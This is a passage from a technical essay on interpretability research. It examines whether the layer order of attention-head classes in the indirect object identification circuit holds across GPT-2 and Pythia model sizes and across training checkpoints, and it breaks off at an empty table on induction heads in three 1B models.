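If an MLP must process the output of a head in layer 5 before another head can use it, the MLP in layer 5 can do this in GPT-2, and a head in layer 6 can read the result. In Pythia, the MLP in layer 5 doesn't receive that head's output. The first MLP that does is in layer 6, so the receiving head can't be earlier than layer 7. If every link in the circuit worked this way, the shorter route would need five layers in Pythia and the longer one seven. Pythia 70M has only six layers, so the longer route wouldn't fit, though it would fit easily if its links were direct.

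It is unclear how many links in the IOI circuit depend on MLPs. Path patching doesn't separate direct links from those that pass through MLPs, because it lets the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP except the first. Disabling the first reversed the sign of the logit difference. In GPT-2, that MLP can process the output of the two duplicate-token heads in layer 0, whereas Pythia's first MLP receives only the embeddings. If those two heads need an MLP to pass on their signal, the equivalent process in Pythia would finish at least one layer later.

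### An order built into the search

Path patching can find S-inhibition heads only in layers before a name mover, so a search that relies on it, such as the one by Tigges and colleagues, will return that order in every model and at every checkpoint.

If a 36-layer model had name movers only in layer 12, and heads in every layer from 5 to 30 that wrote the same signal to avoid "John", the search would label only the heads in layers 5 to 11 as S-inhibition heads. The result would look like the order in GPT-2 small, even though most of the heads writing the signal would come after the name movers.

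Defining S-inhibition heads by their effect on name movers is reasonable, since a head that no name mover can read doesn't inhibit anything. But this definition guarantees that S-inhibition heads come before the name movers they affect, so finding them in that order isn't evidence that the order persists across models. The same objection applies to induction and duplicate-token heads, because the search for them covers only heads that affect the S-inhibition heads.

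The search could still find no S-inhibition heads, for example if a larger model controlled its name movers in some other way. Finding them is therefore evidence that the model uses a similar mechanism.

A fairer test of order would label heads without reference to what comes after them. The attention and copy scores already allow this for induction heads, duplicate-token heads and name movers, if researchers apply them to every head in the model. S-inhibition heads would need a new test, which could look for heads that attend from the final token to the second "John" and whose output indicates the position of the first. Such heads might appear after the name movers, so finding them before the name movers would be evidence of an order that the test itself didn't guarantee.

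### Which pairs are free to vary

The architecture forces an order only between connected heads, not between whole classes. Each S-inhibition head must have at least one name mover after it and must come before every name mover it steers. The two classes can still overlap a great deal in depth.

Suppose a model has S-inhibition heads in layers 3, 14 and 14, and name movers in layers 5, 5 and 16. The S-inhibition head in layer 3 can steer the two name movers in layer 5, and the two in layer 14 can steer the one in layer 16. Every link runs from an earlier layer to a later one, yet the median S-inhibition head is in layer 14 and the median name mover is in layer 5. The S-inhibition head comes first in only five of the nine possible pairs.

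In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition head comes first in all 12 pairs. The name movers are in layers 9, 9 and 10, so the search could not have found an S-inhibition head later than layer 9. If all four had been in layer 9, where they could affect only head 10.0, four pairs would have been in order and eight tied, for a share of 67% with ties counted as half. The clean separation between the classes is a real observation about GPT-2 small, but the share could only have fallen between 67% and 100%.

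| Pair of classes | Connection in the circuit | Order of connected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, induction | Keys | Forced |
| Duplicate-token, S-inhibition | Values and keys | Forced |
| Induction, S-inhibition | Values and keys | Forced |
| S-inhibition, name-mover | Queries | Forced |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | None | Free |
| Duplicate-token, induction | None | Free |
| Name-mover, copy-suppression | Not required | Free |

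Duplicate-token heads and induction heads can appear in either order, because an S-inhibition head can read the outputs of both as long as both types of head are in earlier layers.

Copy-suppression heads are a less clear case. They act only on tokens the model already predicts, so an earlier component must have raised those tokens' scores. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia these heads don't use the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and that both names already have high scores in the heads' input. Name movers may contribute to those scores, but other components could too. In GPT-2 small, the two classes seem linked. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers, the copy-suppression heads worked less strongly against the correct answer, and head 10.7 began to favour it.

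These constraints make a chance match more likely. If the five classes from duplicate-token heads to name movers each occupied a different single layer, they could come in 120 orders. Only three of these are compatible with both routes, because the duplicate-token heads can come before the previous-token heads, between them and the induction heads, or just after the induction heads. If those three orders were equally likely, a new model with this circuit would match the median order in GPT-2 small one time in three. Induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers alone can come in only one order, so a match among those three classes is not evidence.

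### Whether the task itself demands the sequence

A much smaller model shows that the task doesn't require a model to find the repeated name, then suppress it, then copy the other one, with heads in that order. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers without MLPs or normalisation on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must give the other name. With six names and two possible patterns, there are 60 inputs.

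A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A one-layer model with two heads and the same number of parameters reached 100% accuracy. Neither head receives the other's output, so this model has no chain.

The first head copies both opening names. The second mostly contributes the difference between the correct name and the wrong one. If the repeated name is "John", their sum is roughly

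$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}.$$

The two heads' roles overlap somewhat, as the second head also adds something to both names. On average, it attends to the third name and to the opening name that doesn't recur. Its query at the final marker is the same for every input, so the query can't depend on an earlier step that identifies the repeated name. For any two opening names, the head therefore divides its attention between them in the same ratio whichever one recurs. The third name changes only how much attention the two receive in total, since the weights must sum to one.

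This shortcut relies heavily on the fixed format. The repeated name is always in third place, so a model can subtract whatever is there without checking that it is a repeat. Without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%. GPT-2 small doesn't rely on fixed positions in this way. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between the two Johns, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56).

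Adhikari's training batches also contained all 60 inputs, so the perfect score shows that one layer can represent the task, not that the solution would work for new names or longer sentences. Adhikari did not test how varied the sentences would have to be to require a longer chain. Adding heads to one layer can't replace depth indefinitely, at least for chains of induction. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) considers a task with several hops, each leading from a token to whatever followed its last occurrence. A one-layer attention-only model with $k$ heads can't solve it for $k+1$ hops, because a solution would also let it compute whether $k+1$ binary digits contain an odd number of ones, which $k$ heads can't do. A model of this kind with 12 heads, the number in each layer of GPT-2 small, therefore can't solve the task for 13 hops, far more than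 the IOI circuit makes.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. The model could have reproduced the one-layer solution without using the first head's output in the second head, but the second head did use it. Removing that output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, while removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93% and removing it from the keys cut it by 27%. Adhikari's abstract, published in 2026 at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes the link as mainly between queries and keys, although the values mattered almost as much as the queries. Adhikari suggests that training finds a chain across layers more easily than two independent heads in one layer, but the evidence is a single comparison between very small models.

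Unlike the toy model, pretrained models must handle names in any position and already have induction heads that help with other text. Adhikari suggests that such competing demands may make their circuits more complex than the task requires. The toy model shows that the order in GPT-2 small follows from the mechanism GPT-2 small learned, so a larger model has to have the same order only if it has learned the same mechanism. The toy model can't show which solution a pretrained model will learn.

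## Depth order across model sizes

Pythia models mostly solve indirect object identification with the same mechanism as GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found essentially the same mechanism in every model they examined from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger pretrained models could have used a different mechanism, with no comparable order, since small toy models can solve the task without a chain of heads.

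### The same roles from 160M to 2.8B

Tigges and colleagues began with the fully trained Pythia 160M and found a circuit with three steps. Induction heads feed into S-inhibition heads, which influence the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads affect the output. In this model and the four next larger ones, these classes generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step, and more than 70% at the output. At some steps, nearly half of the effect may therefore come from heads outside these classes, and claims about depth order don't cover those heads.

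The one difference is that the circuits in the larger models include duplicate-token heads and the circuit in Pythia 160M does not. GPT-2 small has two routes to the S-inhibition heads, one directly from the duplicate-token heads and one through the induction heads, and Pythia 160M has only the second. Some heads in Pythia 160M may still attend to repeated tokens, but none both affected the S-inhibition heads and passed the test for duplicate-token heads.

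Larger models also use more heads for each role. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each circuit over all checkpoints and found that it correlated with model size at 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for completing a range of years, and 0.6 for pronouns. They interpret this as a diffusion of roles, with more heads sharing each role rather than each head becoming more specialised. The extra heads don't seem to improve performance, since all the models except the 70M one perform about equally well by the end of training.

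Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in only six model sizes, so the correlation of 0.72 is weak evidence. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the six, the 70M model, never learns the task. The component count also includes MLPs, and a search can pick up more components in a model that has more of them.

The median layer is a poor guide to the depth of a class of heads spread across many layers. Tigges and colleagues describe the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads as sometimes "quite diffuse throughout the model".

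These results all concern the roles of a circuit's parts rather than their depths. Comparing depths requires knowing the layers of individual heads, which published lists give for some heads in Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium.

### Pythia 160M beside GPT-2 small

Two papers give the positions of circuit heads in Pythia 160M. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how heads in different layers communicate, used path patching to find an S-inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a name mover, 9.5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which tests AI systems that try to explain circuits automatically, uses a list of heads that it credits to Tigges and colleagues. The list includes four name movers and a copy-suppression head. The table combines the two sources.

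| Head class | GPT-2 small: layers | Relative depth | Pythia 160M: heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5–6 | 0.45–0.55 | 4.11 | 0.36 |
| S-inhibition | 7–8 | 0.64–0.73 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| Name-mover | 9–10 | 0.82–0.91 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 9.5, 10.7 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Copy-suppression | 10–11 | 0.91–1.00 | 9.1 | 0.82 |

(Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small is a previous-token head. The shared number is a coincidence.)

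Although GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M differ in architecture and training, the layout varies little between these two 12-layer models. Each class begins exactly one layer earlier in Pythia 160M. This shift may not be real, because the choice of test alone can produce a one-layer difference, and the Pythia column has only one head for three of the four classes.

The two sources agree more closely on the depth of the name movers than on which heads they are. Head 9.5 is not among the four name movers that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists, but it is in the same range of layers. The difference may arise because *Talking Heads* looked for a connection between an S-inhibition head and a name mover, not for a complete list of name movers.

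*Talking Heads* also gives evidence on whether links between heads in Pythia need an MLP in between, which would lengthen the chain. It calculated from the weights alone how strongly one head's output matches another's input, and found a strong match, by value composition, between head 4.11 and one component of head 6.6. This calculation skips the MLPs, so a strong match suggests a direct link. The paper leaves a full analysis of this connection to later work.

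Induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers come in the same order in both models, but if each type feeds the next, the architecture forces that order. The architecture doesn't fix the order of name movers and copy-suppression heads, and the models are less alike there. Copy-suppression head 9.1 comes after two of the five name movers, shares a layer with two, and comes before one. With ties counted as half, the name mover comes first in 60% of the pairs, compared with 92% in GPT-2 small.

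Even the order of the first three classes depends on whether one identifies induction heads by their attention pattern or by their role in the circuit. In the score maps of *Architecture, Not Scale*, the dominant induction head of Pythia 160M by attention pattern is in layer 8, after the S-inhibition head in layer 6. A head in layer 8 can't affect one in layer 6, so any induction head that feeds the S-inhibition head must be in an earlier layer. The model may use its dominant induction head for something else.

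The class labels are also less clear-cut in Pythia 160M than in GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested the published classes by swapping weights between pairs of heads. If two heads do the same job, the swap should hardly change the model's predictions. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble their own class more than other classes. The published classes scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia 160M, while random groupings scored −0.28 and −0.24. The Pythia classes are better than chance, but the label given to a head near the border between two classes could change the measured depth of either class.

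### From 12 layers to 24 in GPT-2

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each and roughly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to repeat the IOI analysis on this model. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 of their sentences. The researchers found all the components that Wang and colleagues had described, with minor differences.

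Merullo and colleagues were mainly interested in a second task, Colored Objects. The model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. They chose GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does this badly. They compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

The table compares the median layer of each class in the two models.

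| Head class | GPT-2 small: median layer | Relative depth | Heads named in GPT-2 medium | Median layer | Relative depth | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0 | 0/11 = 0.00 | 6.4 | 6 | 6/23 = 0.26 | +0.26 |
| Induction | 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 9.3 | 9 | 9/23 = 0.39 | −0.06 |
| S-inhibition | 7.5 | 7.5/11 = 0.68 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 13 | 13/23 = 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Name-mover | 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | 17 | 17/23 = 0.74 | −0.08 |
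| Copy-suppression | 10.5 | 10.5/11 = 0.95 | 19.1 | 19 | 19/23 = 0.83 | −0.13 |

Absolute layers clearly don't carry over between model sizes, and relative depth is a better predictor. In GPT-2 medium, the median layer is 13 for the S-inhibition heads and 17 for the name movers. If absolute layers carried over, the S-inhibition heads would be around layer 7 or 8 and the name movers around layer 9. A fixed relative depth predicts layers 15.7 and 18.8.

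Those errors look small on a graph but are large enough to send a search to the wrong layers. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are at relative depths of 0.64 to 0.73. In GPT-2 medium, that range covers layers 15 and 16, which both contain name movers but none of the model's three S-inhibition heads.

The duplicate-token heads' apparent shift in the opposite direction is mostly an effect of using the median. Two of the three heads in GPT-2 small are in layer 0, so the median is too, but the third, 3.0, has a relative depth of 0.27, almost the same as head 6.4 in GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues name 6.4 and 9.3 only as examples of their classes, so both rows are weak evidence.

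The list of name movers comes from the Colored Objects task, but Merullo and colleagues report that most of the same heads do the final copying in IOI. They identify heads 15.14 and 16.15 as important in both tasks and 18.5 as more important in IOI. If we count only these three heads, the median layer is 16 and the relative depth is 0.70, which makes the shift −0.12 instead of −0.08.

The depth order is the same in both models. In GPT-2 medium, all three S-inhibition heads come before all five name movers. This is better evidence than the order in GPT-2 small, because the name movers in GPT-2 medium cover more layers, which leaves more room for the two classes to overlap. If all three S-inhibition heads had been in layer 18, where they could still steer head 19.15, they would have come first in only 30% of the pairs (counting ties as half). The lowest possible share in GPT-2 small was 67%.

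The order of all five medians also matches, from duplicate-token heads to copy-suppression heads. The links in the circuit rule out most orders of these classes. If copy-suppression heads could be anywhere, ten orders would remain, because the duplicate-token and induction heads can swap places and the copy-suppression heads can take any of five positions. A match among ten equally likely orders would be mild evidence. The evidence here is weaker because some of the ten are implausible, since a copy-suppression head can act only after something has raised the score of a name.

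A class of heads can keep its place in the depth order while its effect changes. The two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, copy-suppression head 19.1 attends only to the second "John", which is the wrong answer, and lowers its score. This head has the largest effect on the logit difference of any head in Merullo and colleagues' analysis.

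### The same layers in a different task

The Colored Objects circuit offers a check that doesn't depend on the labels from IOI. In that task, content gatherers, rather than S-inhibition heads, direct the name movers' attention. Merullo and colleagues gave them that name because they collect information from the question about which object it concerns. The main ones are 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, with a smaller contribution from 13.3. They signal where the name movers should attend, whereas S-inhibition heads signal where they should not.

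The heads that steer the name movers are in layers 11 to 13 in one task and layers 12 and 13 in the other. Path patching could have found them in any layer below the last name mover. The two kinds of steering happen in nearly the same layers, which suggests that GPT-2 medium does this sort of work at a particular depth, though this evidence comes from only one model.

The overlap in layers may also reduce accuracy. GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, and its three S-inhibition heads, though active, spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and it reached 93.7% when they also forced head 19.1 to do so. The name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

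Merullo and colleagues speculate that the S-inhibition heads can't direct themselves because the content gatherers haven't finished before they run. The layer numbers fit this idea, since S-inhibition head 12.3 can read the output of content gatherers 11.6 and 11.7, but not that of 12.15 in its own layer or 13.3 in the next. Merullo and colleagues suggest that deeper models might avoid the problem if the content gatherers finish sooner or if there are more S-inhibition heads in later layers. A larger model could then do better partly because its classes of heads are arranged differently, which would be a reason to expect the layout to change with size. The results described here don't test this idea.

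### Induction heads in small and large models

The clearest evidence against a fixed relative depth concerns induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found them in the last or second-to-last layer of the small models, but most were in the first half of the models with 24 and 40 layers.

The class's relative depth falls from near 1 to below 0.5 as models get deeper. The GPT-2 induction heads in the previous tables fit the second half of this trend, with those in GPT-2 small at 0.45 to 0.55 and the one named in GPT-2 medium at 0.39. Pythia 160M fits less neatly because its head 4.11 is at 0.36, although the model has only 12 layers.

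Part of the movement is unavoidable, because an induction head in a two-layer model can only be in the last layer, at a relative depth of 1. This doesn't explain why the heads don't stay near the end in a 40-layer model, which has no such constraint. They may come earlier because a larger model has more uses for their output. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads and name movers have to come after the induction heads. A model that only copies repeated text doesn't need those later heads.

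Trott cites the same paper for the claim that induction heads tend to have similar relative positions across models. This may hold among the larger models, where most of the heads are "before the halfway point", but it can't hold between a small model with induction heads in its last layer and a 40-layer model with most of them in its first half.

Depth order is less affected. Induction heads can move much closer to the start of a model and still come after previous-token heads and before S-inhibition heads.

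### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium are each a single training run, so the shifts between them could be chance. Trott addresses this by studying Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs with different random seeds for each size. Trott examined each of the 36 runs at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps and the last three from steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000.

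At each checkpoint, Trott computed every head's previous-token score on the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, instead of on random tokens. Trott then tracked each run over time using the highest score any head reached at each checkpoint.

The timing was very consistent across runs. A single smooth curve of training step alone, fitted to all the runs, explained 95% of the variance in the highest score. The score began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. On average, the curves of two runs had a correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. Size made a small difference. Larger models began to rise earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. In the 14M model, the rise came at about the same step whichever story Trott used.

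The positions of the previous-token heads varied more. In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Those layers have relative depths of 0.6 and 0.8 if the numbering starts at 0, or 0.4 and 0.6 if it starts at 1. Across the four sizes, Trott found little consistency in position, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Averaged over all heads, attention to the previous token was lower in later layers (coefficient for layer depth −0.11, standard error 0.005).

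These positional results are harder to interpret than the timing results. The coefficient describes all heads, most of which are not previous-token heads, so it doesn't locate the few that are. It also describes only a linear trend, so it can't represent a peak in the middle layers. Trott tried another measure, the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one. The timing results stayed the same, but the positional results changed, which makes them a poor basis for claims about where a class of heads belongs.

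The contrast between "when" and "where" also depends partly on how depth is measured. The runs of the 14M model differ by a single layer, the smallest difference possible in a six-layer model. That is close agreement by layer number, but it is a difference of 0.2 in relative depth, which is more than the shift of any class between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium except the poorly measured duplicate-token heads.

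Changing only the random seed moved the strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 14M by 0.2 of the model's depth. Seeds may make less difference, relative to depth, in a 24-layer model, and S-inhibition heads may vary less than previous-token heads because they have to fit between two other classes. But until someone trains a larger model with several seeds and locates its S-inhibition heads each time, we can't rule out chance as the cause of a shift of about 0.1 between two GPT-2 sizes.

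The heads in the 14M model are also later than the previous-token heads of GPT-2 small, which are at relative depths of 0.18 and 0.36. Trott identified heads by attention alone and did not test what the model uses them for, so they may not be the heads that feed an induction head.

### Four stages as a prediction

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) propose that language models generally process text in four stages, ordered by depth. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, and the next layers build up features of the text. From about the middle onwards, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Lad and colleagues base this account partly on experiments in which deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers did surprisingly little damage to the models' predictions.

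In the IOI circuit, the account predicts that previous-token heads appear near the start, followed by duplicate-token and induction heads, then name movers in the second half and copy-suppression heads near the end. If the stages take up similar fractions of every model, each class of head should also stay within a broad range of relative depths.

Name movers fit the depth order best. Those listed for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia 160M are all at relative depths between 0.65 and 0.91. The induction heads that feed the circuit also fit, at 0.36 to 0.55. Copy-suppression heads fit less well. They are in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, but in GPT-2 medium four layers follow copy-suppression head 19.1, and in Pythia 160M a name mover comes after copy-suppression head 9.1. The heads Trott reports in the 14M model are too late for the first stage, though the general decline in attention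 to the previous token is consistent with that stage.

S-inhibition heads fit the account less well. In all three models they are at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.73, where layers should be turning features into candidate tokens, but their output is mainly a pointer to a position in the sentence, which is more like a feature than a candidate. This doesn't contradict the account, which describes what a layer mostly does over all kinds of text, so individual heads can do something else. For the same reason, the account can't be used to predict a particular head's depth to within a few layers.

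The order might persist even in models that share no particular circuit, because a model has to identify what is in the text before it can choose among continuations. Heads that detect repetition would therefore tend to come before heads that write to the output, whether or not one feeds the other. This matters for pairs such as induction heads and copy-suppression heads, which don't have to be connected.

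The layer-swapping experiments leave open whether exact order matters for IOI, though they might seem to suggest that it hardly does. Swapping layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small would put two of its three name movers ahead of two of its four S-inhibition heads, so those name movers would lose part of the signal that steers them. Few predictions in ordinary text depend on the connection between these heads, so a score averaged over such text would barely change.

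### Layer count or parameter count

GPT-2 medium has more layers and more parameters than GPT-2 small, so the shift in relative depth could come from either. Comparing Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B can separate the two, because 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers while 1B has only 16. Pythia 410M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 medium, so GPT-2 medium is a reasonable starting point for a prediction.

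If the S-inhibition heads of Pythia 410M are around layer 13, as in GPT-2 medium, and the number of layers determines their position, they should also be around layer 13 in the 1.4B model. In the 1B model, their relative depth should fall between the values for 12-layer and 24-layer models, at about 0.64, which is layer 9 or 10.

If the number of parameters sets the position of the S-inhibition heads, that position should differ between the two 24-layer models. In GPT-2, the heads' relative depth was 0.12 lower in the model with three times the parameters. The 1.4B model has more than three times the parameters of the 410M model, so a similar drop would put its heads at a relative depth of 0.45, or around layer 10. In the 1B model they would be around layer 7.

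| What sets the position | Pythia 410M (24 layers) | Pythia 1B (16 layers) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 13 | 9–10 | 13 |
| Number of parameters | 13 | 7 | 10 |

These numbers are rough extrapolations from one pair of models. The hypothesis that components stay at a fixed absolute layer is easier to reject, at least for name movers, because their median layer in GPT-2 medium is 17 and the last layer of Pythia 1B is 15.

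The comparison of the 410M and 1.4B models is the cleaner test, because both have the same number of layers and heads and the predictions are three layers apart. Three layers is more than the one-layer difference that changing the test made in GPT-2 small, but it is only 0.13 of the depth of a 24-layer model, which is less than the difference between seeds in Pythia 14M. A single run of each model might therefore not be enough. Tigges and colleagues' circuits cover all three sizes, so listing the S-inhibition heads in those circuits by layer would be enough for a first attempt.

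## Depth order across training checkpoints

An attention head stays in the same layer throughout training, but its role can change. A class of heads therefore gets deeper or shallower only when heads in one layer stop performing a function and heads in another layer start. This turnover happens often. The classes keep their order if the new heads are at roughly the same depth as the old ones.

### Changing roles in Pythia 160M

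Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads of Pythia 160M through training. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday") and help the model complete a range of years. The main successor head, 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which some components compensate for the loss of others, may contribute to this stability, but they leave the exact mechanism to future work.

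The successor function moved from a relative depth of 0.45 to 1.00, more than half the model. The test for successor heads suggests why it could move so far. The test passes a word through the first MLP and then through the head's value and output matrices, without input from any other head. If a successor head needs nothing more in practice, it can work in almost any layer. Most heads in the IOI circuit can work in fewer layers, because they need the output of earlier heads or provide input to later ones.

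Understanding what the loss of name mover 4.6 did to the IOI circuit requires knowing where the other heads are. Tigges and colleagues' diagram of the circuit in the fully trained Pythia 160M shows more heads than the two sources compared earlier.

| Head class | Heads in Pythia 160M | Median layer | Relative depth | Relative depth in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
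| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Name-mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 8.5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Copy-suppression | 8.9, 9.1, 9.5 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The medians come in the same order as in GPT-2 small, and each is between half a layer and one and a half layers earlier. Name movers and copy-suppression heads overlap completely, however. The name mover comes first in exactly 50% of the pairs, counting ties as half, so these two classes have no order in this model. (The diagram lists 9.5 as a copy-suppression head, whereas *Talking Heads* described it as a name mover.)

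Losing head 4.6 raised the median layer of the name movers, by an amount that depends on which others were active at the time. The median rose from 4 to 8.5 if 4.6 was the only name mover, but only from 8 to 8.5 if the four final name movers were already active.

A name mover in layer 4 doesn't fit the usual order. In the finished model, the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers are in layers 6 and 7, which is too late to affect a head in layer 4. Either the model had other S-inhibition heads in its first four layers at that point in training, or head 4.6 copied names without being steered. The second explanation seems more likely, since the copy score measures only what a head writes, not what determines where it attends.

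Head 4.6 also appears as an induction head in the diagram of the finished circuit. Induction heads copy the token they attend to, so one could pass the copy test without ever working like the later name movers. Head 4.6 may have kept its attention pattern and lost only its ability to copy names. In that case, the early position of the name-mover class would partly reflect how researchers label the heads.

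Tigges and colleagues trace these changes in a figure that follows eleven heads besides 4.6 and the two successor heads. Four of the eleven are in layers 4 and 5, and seven are in layers 8 to 10. In the finished circuit, the early group includes two of the three induction heads, and the late group includes three of the four name movers and all the copy-suppression heads. If heads swapped roles within either group, a class of heads would shift by at most two layers. The name movers could come before the induction heads only if heads swapped roles between the groups.

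The figure doesn't include S-inhibition heads, so it can't show whether they stayed between the two groups. Its copy-suppression scores are also hard to interpret. The axis ends at about 0.006, far below the 10% that Tigges and colleagues required for the label, which suggests the figure uses a different scale.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same while the heads that carry it out change. They base this on the three path-patching ratios. Each ratio is the share of the total effect at one step of the circuit that comes from the expected classes of heads. It depends on the set $C$ of heads that pass the tests for those classes and the set $U$ of heads that could affect the receivers. For example, for the step from S-inhibition heads to name movers, $U$ contains every head in the layers before the name movers.

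The ratios changed little after the circuit formed, and Tigges and colleagues saw no dramatic shift in any model's ratios when heads changed roles.

The ratio can stay steady while depth changes a lot, because $C$ is chosen again at every checkpoint. Suppose a name mover in layer 4 has an effect of 1, name movers in layer 9 have a combined effect of 2, and all heads have a total effect of 4. The ratio is 3/4, or 75%. If the head in layer 4 stops working and a head in layer 10 replaces it with the same effect, the ratio is still 75%, but the name movers' effect-weighted mean layer rises from 7.3 to 9.3.

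The set $U$ does depend on depth. In Pythia 160M, a name mover in layer 4 has 48 heads in earlier layers, while one in layer 10 has 120. If the name movers shift to later layers, more heads can affect them, including heads outside the known classes. The S-inhibition ratio would then fall unless the S-inhibition heads kept their share of the total effect. A steady ratio is therefore some evidence that these heads still controlled the name movers.

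It adds nothing about their order, because the architecture forces S-inhibition heads to come before the name movers they steer.

The published curves begin between 20 and 30 billion tokens. Head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover at about 30 billion, so the curves omit most of the period in which it had this role. The curves are therefore much better evidence about the last nine tenths of training than about the period when the circuit included a name mover in layer 4.

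### Overlap between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many components a circuit keeps from one checkpoint to another. They used the Jaccard similarity, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

They measured how similar the circuit at each checkpoint was to those at all previous checkpoints, and smoothed the scores by averaging each new value with the running average. Larger models generally had higher average similarity and fewer sharp drops, while similarity fluctuated more in the 70M and 160M models. In the pronoun task, the circuit could change substantially even late in training.

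Comparing each circuit with the final one instead showed that components were swapped at every checkpoint, although overall similarity increased over time. When the connections between components were weighted by importance, similarity rose slowly and more smoothly, and stayed high at the end. Many of the swaps therefore probably involve connections of little importance.

Larger models may score as more stable partly because their circuits have more components. Replacing one component lowers the similarity to 19/21, or 0.90, in a circuit of 20, but only to 99/101, or 0.98, in a circuit of 100. Adding components also lowers the similarity, even if none are removed. If a circuit grows from 30 components to 60 and keeps all the original ones, the similarity is 0.5. Circuit size fluctuated considerably in some of the models.

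The Jaccard similarity also falls by the same amount whether a head in layer 8 is replaced by another head in layer 8 or by one in layer 2. These results therefore show that heads often enter and leave circuits, but not whether the classes change depth. They do suggest that Pythia 160M, in which Tigges and colleagues traced individual heads, is one of the less stable models.

### Induction heads in three 1B models

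Turnover isn't limited to small models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three open models with 16 layers each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Pythia, the oldest of the three, was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with about 3 trillion for OLMo and about 5 trillion for OLMoE.

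Xu tested every head at eight to ten checkpoints per model, using 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which the last token, A, also appears earlier, followed by B. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times a baseline level. Xu then compared the induction heads at the end of training with those at the first checkpoint where any head met this threshold.

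The two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. With thresholds from 30 to 100 times the baseline, the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The heads that dropped out included strong ones. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint, 7.15 and 6.1, fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end.

The table shows which heads left, stayed and joined. Xu doesn't list every set in this form, but most of the table follows from the similarities and the published scores.

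| Model | Left | Stayed | Joined | Median layer at formation | Final median layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
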